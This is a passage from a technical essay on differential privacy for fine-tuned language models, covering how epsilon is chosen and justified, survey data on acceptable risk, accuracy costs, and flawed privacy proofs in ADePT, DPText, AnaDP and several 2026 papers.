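A more pragmatic defence is that a weak guarantee is better than none. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Damien Desfontaines argues that organisations that reject a large ε usually turn to improvised methods rather than keep their data private. If an attack on a DP model succeeds, its developer can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful, whereas an improvised method may need a complete redesign. Noor and colleagues tested one such method, clipping without noise. It reduced extraction from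 some models, but for Gemma-3-1B it raised the share of extracted secrets from 62% to 83% when each secret appeared 50 times.

Critics reply that a large ε makes the formal guarantee nearly empty, and that the failure of weak attacks cannot make up for this. Better canaries have already raised the measured leakage of models whose proved ε stayed the same. In the talk *People, language, large language models, and privacy*, Habernal (2025) said that usable results at ε above 100 mean "no privacy" for systems that rewrite texts under local DP. A DP claim with a large ε can also give a product respectability it does not deserve. Cyffers recalls that Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first DP system but allowed 16 per person per day, so the total soon became meaningless.

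Cyffers nevertheless argues that choosing ε is not differential privacy's real problem. Privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, and people who hear that nobody knows how to set ε may choose methods with no guarantee at all. Researchers who compete for the smallest ε also have an incentive to protect less, for example only the labels in a dataset. Cyffers concludes that the choice of neighbouring datasets and outputs deserves more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

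The firm's numbers support much of this. Its ε of 2 becomes about 7 if it counts tuning, 19 if it shuffled its batches, and more than 100 for a customer with 50 messages. Halving the original ε would matter much less than any of these changes. But the size of ε still needs to be justified, because values of 1 and 8 are within one order of magnitude, yet they cap the debt collector's certainty at 23% and 99.7% respectively.

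If the firm can make a useful assistant only at ε = 8, DP-SGD is still a better choice than ordinary fine-tuning, but the firm should describe DP as a precaution and not advertise the model as private. Cyffers similarly suggests using DP with a large ε without claiming full privacy.

### What people say they would accept

Few studies have asked the people whose text is at stake what risk they would accept. For *To Share or Not to Share*, Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) recruited 311 people online, 87% of them in the United Kingdom. Some imagined that their doctor wanted to share their medical record for research, and others that a non-profit wanted their last 30 days of chat messages to build a free language-learning app. Each person chose 225 times whether to share, and each time saw the risk in the form "in 1 out of 10,000 cases data misuse can occur", with a different number.

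The participants never saw ε or heard about differential privacy. Weiss and colleagues calculated the stated risk from ε and the number of people in the dataset, n. They imagined an attacker who starts with a 1/n chance of guessing correctly and can reach a certainty of at most

ρ = 1/(1 + (n − 1) · e^−ε).

The stated risk was the increase from 1/n to ρ, divided by 1 − 1/n. The researchers used the answers to estimate the ε at which people refused half the time.

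| People in the dataset | Chat messages | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Most refused at any ε | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | Most refused at any ε | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 2.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58 | 4.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.01 | 5.93 |

Weiss and colleagues conclude that no single ε suits everyone. They add that an ε between 3 and 6, typical of research on language models, would require data from ten million people.

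The medical column shows why these thresholds are difficult to use. When put back into the formula, all five of its values correspond to a stated risk between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 27,000. People were fairly consistent about the risk they would take, so the rise in ε from 0.08 to 5.93 comes mostly from the assumption that the attacker starts with a 1/n chance. The debt collector, who already suspects one particular customer, starts with a much higher chance. A developer therefore cannot justify a large ε just by pointing to a large dataset.

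Habernal also overstates the result in the talk, saying roughly that nobody would share their data at ε above 4.5. In the study, about half the answers were still "share" at ε = 4.54, averaged over both scenarios and with ten million people in the dataset.

With 5,000 customers, the firm falls between the first two rows, where most people would not share chat messages at any ε. This is a reason for caution, but it is not conclusive, because the choices were hypothetical and the phrase "data misuse" is vague. The firm could ask its own customers a more precise question, such as whether they would accept that a suspicious person's certainty might rise from 10% to 45%.

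### What a smaller ε costs in quality

In their privacy experiments, Noor and colleagues also measured accuracy on two ordinary tasks, sorting news articles into four topics and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | News, no DP | News, ε = 5 | Sentences, no DP | Sentences, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
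| Gemma-3-1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

Random guessing would score 33% on the sentence task, so VaultGemma learned nothing useful there. These losses are probably larger than necessary, because Noor and colleagues used batches of 64, very small for private training, for every model to keep the comparison fair.

Private fine-tuning can also do damage that accuracy on such tasks doesn't measure. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* (September 2026) tests whether it makes a model state more falsehoods. The paper uses GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science topics that Wikipedia added after GPT-J's original training data ended. The fine-tuned models were given article titles and wrote the articles. Another model then split each generated article into single claims and checked them against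 Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning produced more false claims than ordinary fine-tuning. It changed little from the original model, so most of the gap came from a failure to learn new facts. Five computer science students checked a sample of the AI articles by hand. They found that, in the better articles, the source supported 54% of claims without DP and 32% at ε = 16.

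One likely cause is that the private models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. Perplexity, the usual quality measure in DP research, did not reveal the problem. The model with ε = 16 often had better perplexity than the model without DP but wrote fewer correct claims. A firm that chose ε by perplexity alone would miss this problem.

Another experiment in the same study trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 appearances were not enough. Losing a fact that 60 records share is a side effect of the noise. The invented facts filled only 580 records per pass, and a larger dataset like the firm's could tolerate more noise, but the firm should not expect its assistant to learn a new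 refund rule from a few dozen messages. It can supply such rules from its public help pages instead.

### What a justification should contain

Khavkin and Toch surveyed 140 commercial and governmental uses of differential privacy and found that some organisations chose ε arbitrarily, while others based it on common practice, accuracy or regulation. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic research. These medians are a poor guide for the firm, because they combine daily and one-off releases and cover many kinds of data besides text. OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, notes in its registry of deployments that there are few guidelines for choosing thresholds and that the right choice often depends on the context.

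Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a registry of differential privacy deployments. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), they wanted it to record how and why organisations chose their parameters.

1. The harm in question, and what ε allows a named attacker to learn about one customer. An example is the debt collector's rise from 10% to at most 45%.
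2. The number of units and the resulting δ, with μ or the whole curve.
3. The quality of the assistant at several values of ε, compared with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning. At the customer level, the firm could compare ε = 2, which needs σ ≈ 14, with ε = 8, which needs σ ≈ 4.
4. The alternatives, such as using invented conversations or not fine-tuning at all.
5. Whether the task needs private facts. Cyffers warns that no ε helps if a model's purpose is to predict what it should hide. An assistant that drafts replies can work from general patterns, but one that predicts which customers will default cannot.
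6. Who made the decision, whether customers had a say, and when the firm will review it.

Desfontaines describes what a developer should do before accepting a large ε. In an invented example, a hospital model needs ε = 42 to be useful. Better accounting reduces this to 21 for a patient, and a finer analysis finds an ε of 7 for one hospital visit and 2 for one diagnosis. The patient's ε is still 21, because the smaller values cover only a single visit or diagnosis. The developer then attacks the model before deciding whether to release it.

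Fine-tuning papers usually give much less justification for ε and δ. Noor and colleagues introduce ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ as their main setting without giving a reason. Their training set has 83,450 records, so δ is only just below 1/n, and a mechanism that published each record with probability δ would expose 0.83 records on average. Their ε applies to one record, although some phone numbers appear in 50 records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* also gives no reason when it introduces ε = 8 and 16, and it calls the privacy unit a 512-token sequence in one place and a document in another.

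Papers that experiment on Wikipedia articles and planted phone numbers can leave their choice of ε unjustified with little harm, because nobody has to trust the resulting models. But when a developer copies ε = 8 from such a paper into a claim about customers' messages, the paper provides no argument that 8 is safe for those customers.

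## Errors in published language-processing papers

A developer who copies a method from a paper also copies any mistake in its privacy proof. The two best-documented mistakes in language processing are in ADePT and DPText, two systems published at academic conferences. Both systems turn a single text into a list of numbers and add noise before anyone else receives it, as in local DP. Neither trains a model with DP-SGD, so their failures are not evidence that fine-tuned models leak. The mistakes are still relevant to DP-SGD because it also limits how far one record can move a list of numbers and then adds noise to match that limit.

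### ADePT measured distance the wrong way

ADePT, which Krishna and colleagues at Amazon Alexa published in 2021, rewrites sentences so that people can share them without disclosing the originals. One of its test datasets consists of requests for flights. A rewritten request should not reveal whether its author wanted to fly from Tacoma to San Jose or from Phoenix to San Diego, so any two sentences count as neighbours.

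1. An encoder turns the sentence into a list of n numbers.
2. If the Euclidean length of the list exceeds C, the system shrinks the list to length C.
3. It adds random noise to each number.
4. A decoder turns the noisy list back into a sentence.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale b. Moving one number by t changes the log-probability of an output by at most t/b. These changes add up over all n numbers, so the privacy loss can reach the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, divided by b. To guarantee ε, b must be at least the largest possible value of that sum divided by ε.

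Krishna and colleagues reasoned that two lists of length at most C are at most 2C apart, and set b = 2C/ε. This is correct for Euclidean distance, but the sum of absolute differences can be larger. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, gives a counterexample with n = 2:

(2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3).

Each list has a Euclidean length of about 0.94C, so clipping leaves both unchanged. They differ by 4C/3 in each number, which makes a sum of 8C/3. The privacy loss can therefore reach

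(8C/3) / (2C/ε) = 4ε/3,

a third more than the proof allows. In general, the worst pair has C/√n in every place of one list and −C/√n in every place of the other. The sum is then n · 2C/√n = 2C√n, so the true sensitivity is √n times the one in the proof.

| Length of the list (n) | Sensitivity in the proof | True sensitivity | True ε if the claim is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2C | 2.8C | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2C | 11.3C | 5.7 |
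| 1,024 | 2C | 64C | 32 |

Krishna and colleagues did not publish n. For the values Habernal considers typical, 32 to 1,024, the sensitivity in the proof is about 6 to 32 times too small. Habernal contacted them several times to rule out a misprint in the formula but received no reply.

To see how many real texts the error might affect, Habernal simulated 10,000 lists and found that, at n = 32, almost every pair was more than 2C apart after clipping. Habernal concludes that almost none of the data would be protected. This is slightly too strong, because those pairs are still protected, with a larger ε. By a rough estimate, two unrelated lists of 32 numbers, both at the clipping limit, are about 6.4C apart, so their privacy loss is about 3.2 times the claimed ε.

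The counterexample concerns the noisy list. It disproves the theorem because the theorem was supposed to hold for any decoder, including one that reveals the whole list. ADePT releases only the sentence that its decoder makes from the list. A decoder could in principle throw away the excess information, but no proof covers the actual system.

Habernal proposes either clipping the sum of absolute values to C instead of the Euclidean length, or keeping the Euclidean clipping and using the true sensitivity of 2C√n. For a list of 1,024 numbers of similar size, either change makes the noise 32 times larger relative to the numbers, so Habernal expects the published accuracy to fall. Gaussian noise would also work with Euclidean clipping, but the guarantee would then need a δ above zero.

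### DPText drew its noise from the wrong formula

DPText, which Beigi and colleagues introduced in 2019, also adds Laplace noise to a list of numbers that represents a text. Habernal examined it because its accuracy looked too good for such a small ε, and found a mistake in how it generated the noise.

Computers usually produce Laplace noise by drawing a number at random from an interval, with every value equally likely, and putting it into a formula. Two versions are correct, where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones:

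- Draw u between 0 and 1 and compute −b · sgn(u − 0.5) · ln(1 − 2|u − 0.5|).
- Draw v between −0.5 and 0.5 and compute −b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|).

DPText drew its number between 0 and 1, as in the first version, but put it into the second formula.

| Number drawn | Correct noise | DPText's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.61b | 0.22b |
| 0.25 | −0.69b | 0.69b |
| 0.40 | −0.22b | 1.61b |
| 0.75 | 0.69b | None, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined |

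Half of the draws are undefined, and the other half always produce positive noise. The code is not public, so Habernal assumes it either replaced the undefined values with zero or drew again. In both cases the noise is never negative.

Suppose a true value is either 0 or 1, and DPText publishes 0.1. The noise is never negative, so the true value must be 0, and the privacy loss is infinite. This happens too often for a small δ to cover. If the code replaced invalid draws with new ones and the claimed ε was 1, a true value of 0 would produce a number below 1 in 63% of cases. If the code replaced them with zeros, half of all the published numbers would equal the true values.

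The error can be fixed by using either formula with its own interval and then measuring the accuracy again. DPText also learns its ε during training, so a corrected version would still need a proof that the learned value reveals nothing about the training texts. The wrong formula appeared in papers from 2019 and 2021 and in a US patent application, so its repeated publication was not evidence that it was correct.

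### A similar gap in a fine-tuning method

Standard DP-SGD avoids ADePT's mistake because it clips by Euclidean length, the same measure that the theorem for Gaussian noise uses. This match depends on adding the same amount of noise to every weight. AnaDP, a private fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds less noise to weights that it rates as important and more to the others. An appendix to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* disputes AnaDP's privacy proof on two grounds.

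The proof relies on keeping the average of 1/variance across the weights the same as in DP-SGD. But a record's entire clipped gradient may fall on the weight with the least noise. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and C = 1, and DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. Another method uses a standard deviation of 0.1 for one weight and about 1.05 for the other 999. The average of 1/variance is still about 1. But for a record whose gradient falls on the first weight, μ is 10 instead of 1, and the attacker will nearly always detect the record.

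AnaDP also calculates the importance of each weight from the same private gradients that the noise is meant to protect. The size of the noise therefore depends on the data, which the standard analysis does not account for.

The appendix treats AnaDP's guarantee as unverified because no known published proof deals with both problems. In its experiments, AnaDP also did little to reduce false statements compared with DP-SGD. Yet *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, describes AnaDP as improving accuracy while maintaining privacy.

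### Sorting the mistakes

*DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge privacy claims. Of its 713 questions, 125 concern algorithms from research papers, and in 83 of these the claimed guarantee is false. It sorts the false claims into eight patterns. Seven describe what went wrong, and each fits at least one real case. The eighth, for errors already in the literature, describes where a mistake came from and would include both ADePT and DPText.

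| Pattern | What a reader should check | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed guarantee | Whether the theorem supports the stated ε for the stated unit | The remark by Vu and colleagues that a sentence-level guarantee can extend to documents |
| Wrong amount of noise | Whether the noise matches the true sensitivity | ADePT |
| Broken step | Whether the procedure matches the one in the proof | DPText |
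| Mismatched assumptions | Whether the proof and the code use the same neighbours, distance and sampling | Shuffled batches reported with an ε for Poisson sampling |
| Unprotected step that depends on the data | Whether private data affects any setting without noise | AnaDP's importance scores |
| Private quantity treated as public | Whether the procedure uses the exact number of records | A batch divisor calculated from the size of the dataset |
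| Impossible claim | Whether any theorem could support it | Converting an (ε, δ) pair to a finite μ without knowing the mechanism |

The patterns overlap. ADePT's noise was too small because its proof assumed the wrong distance.

Wang and colleagues created most of the false claims by changing a correct algorithm, its assumptions or its stated guarantee, so their numbers do not measure which mistakes researchers make most often. The real cases cannot measure this either, partly because people look hardest at results that seem too good, as Habernal did with DPText. The audit that found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries comes closer to a count, but it covers software, not papers.

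Small changes in wording can turn a true claim into a false one. If a team divides its messages into groups that share no message and runs a private procedure on each group, the ε for the whole is the largest ε of any group. In one DPrivBench question, the claim is the same, but the condition is only that consecutive groups share no message. The first and third groups could then be identical, and the εs for their messages would add up. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in every attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it once in five tries.

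The benchmark's answer to another question may also be wrong. The question concerns a private average of n numbers, each clipped to between −C and C, in which the sum leaves out the last number. Wang and colleagues mark the privacy claim as false because, they say, the omission doubles the sensitivity. But the question uses add-or-remove neighbours. If the records keep their order, adding one changes the sum by at most C, because the sum gains only the new record or, if that comes last, the record before it. The answer "false" seems to need a further assumption, for instance that the records may change order. Nearly all the models answered "true", which may be correct.

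An AI model is still useful for a first check. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, answered 88% of the research-level questions correctly without tools. However, about one in five of the guarantees it accepted was false according to the benchmark, so its approval cannot replace a proof.

### Words that promise more than ε

Some papers have a sound theorem but overstate what it guarantees, often in the paragraphs that introduce differential privacy, before any value of ε appears. The two 2026 papers above do this, and so does *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing which layers of a model to fine-tune privately. The last column of the table below shows how certain the debt collector, starting at 10%, could become at the values of ε in each paper's fine-tuning experiments.

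| Paper | What DP supposedly ensures | ε | Highest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning* | That it is "impossible for external observers to infer any individual data" | 1, 4 | 23%, 86% |
| Sha and colleagues | That an attacker "cannot reliably infer" whether someone's data was included | 1, 5, 10 | 23%, 94%, 99.96% |
| *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* | That "any individual's data cannot be inferred from a query" | 8, 16 | 99.7%, 99.9999% |

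"Impossible" would be correct only if ε and δ were both zero. Sha and colleagues' more careful wording is reasonable at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10. The percentages show that the theorem does not support the wording, not that these models leak. All three sentences also refer to an individual, but the guarantees cover a training record.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* makes the opposite mistake. It warns that DP guarantees would be invalid if the fine-tuning data overlapped with the pre-training data. Overlap does not affect the inequality, because the base model is the same for both neighbouring datasets. By the paper's own standard, its guarantee would fail for most of its fine-tuning data, because 20,000 of the 20,355 articles were random Wikipedia articles that had probably been in the pre-training data.

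A simple correction is to put ε into the sentence, for example "At ε = 4, someone who is 10% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 86% sure." Readers can then decide whether that is private enough.

### Reading three recent fine-tuning papers

The table applies the reporting list of Ponomareva and colleagues to the same three papers and compares the entries on which they differ. All three use central DP in training and rely on the standard analysis of clipped and noised gradients.

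| Item | *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* | *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning* | Sha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accesses covered | One fine-tuning run | Two stages in the theorem, but unclear for the main results | Creating artificial examples, then one fine-tuning run |
| Unit | A 512-token sequence in some places, a document in another | One training example | One record |
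| Neighbouring relation | Add-or-remove | "Neighboring datasets", without a definition | Datasets "differing by one record" |
| Accounting | PLD, with credit for random sampling | A numerical accountant | Background section describes Rényi DP |
| Batches | 4,096 sequences | 32 examples | 64 out of 1,024 records |
| Result | ε of 8 and 16, δ = n^−1.1 | ε of 1 and 4, δ of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | ε of 1, 5 and 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
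| Code | Public | Public | Public |

A missing or unclear entry is a reason to ask the researchers about it and does not prove a mistake. Each of these papers raises at least one question whose answer affects what its ε means.

The main question about *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* is the privacy unit. If the software kept only one sequence per article, the paper's two descriptions of the unit agree. If it split long articles into several sequences, the ε = 8 guarantee covers only a part of each. By the general group-privacy formula, an article that fills two sequences would then have ε = 16 and a δ of up to about 0.05, and one that fills three would have no guarantee.

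Sha and colleagues' method has more steps to check. They ask a commercial language model to write examples from a general prompt such as "write a movie review". Each private record then counts as a vote for the example most like it, and the method adds noise to the vote counts. They get the labels from a second set of noisy counts. They use the resulting examples to decide which layers to train, then fine-tune those layers on the private records.

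Choosing layers with the artificial examples is post-processing, so it adds nothing to ε. The 300 "non-DP" training steps mentioned in the experimental settings are also post-processing, because they belong to the pre-fine-tuning stage, which runs on the same examples.

Sha and colleagues' definition of neighbouring datasets allows either adding or removing a record or replacing one, but their noise is sufficient only for adding or removing. Adding or removing a record changes one vote count by 1, which is the sensitivity they use. Replacing a record can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of √2.

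The paper's formula for the total ε covers the artificial examples and the final run, but not the comparisons on benchmark data used to find that training 15 layers worked best and that an ε of 0.3 was a good share for the examples. This does no harm with public benchmarks, but a firm that repeated the comparisons on its own messages would have to include them in its total. It would also have to check that the code forms batches by random sampling. Each record enters about 62 batches over 1,000 steps, and by a rough estimate the claimed ε of 5 would be about 24 without the reduction that random sampling allows.

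*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning* raises the most serious question. Its method, DP-SFT, first fine-tunes the model briefly and extracts the 32 or 64 main directions in which the weights move. These directions define a subspace. DP-SFT then trains privately, keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in the subspace. Adding noise to 32 numbers does far less damage than adding it to all 125 million of the model's weights, but the subspace itself can reveal the data used to find it.

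The mechanism in the privacy theorem deals with this by adding noise in both stages and splitting ε between them. Elsewhere, the paper recommends taking the subspace from a related public dataset instead, which uses no privacy budget. Both options are sound, and the paper tests each at a total ε of 4 on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB.

| How the model was trained | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on IMDB |
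|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on all weights | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Subspace from the private data, with noise | 78.9% | 86.0% |
| Subspace from the other review dataset | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| DP-SFT in the main results | 93.2% | 93.5% |

The main results are better than either private option, and the paper does not explain which subspace produced them. The split of ε cannot explain the gap, because the second stage of the noisy test had an ε of 1, and the main results at ε = 1 are still 93.3% and 92.9%. The subspace may have come from another public dataset, in which case the privacy claim holds. If it came from the private reviews without noise, the stated ε covers only the second stage, and nothing limits what the subspace reveals about those reviews.

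Unlike standard DP-SGD, the printed algorithm also divides the sum of the clipped gradients by the batch size before adding the full noise. With batches of 32, this gives 32 times as much noise as the guarantee needs. The extra noise would reduce accuracy but not privacy. This may only be a slip in the printed version, so it is worth checking the code before drawing conclusions.

The firm could use DP-SFT on its support messages by taking the subspace from public customer-service conversations and naming that dataset in its claim. Accuracy should then be closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth.
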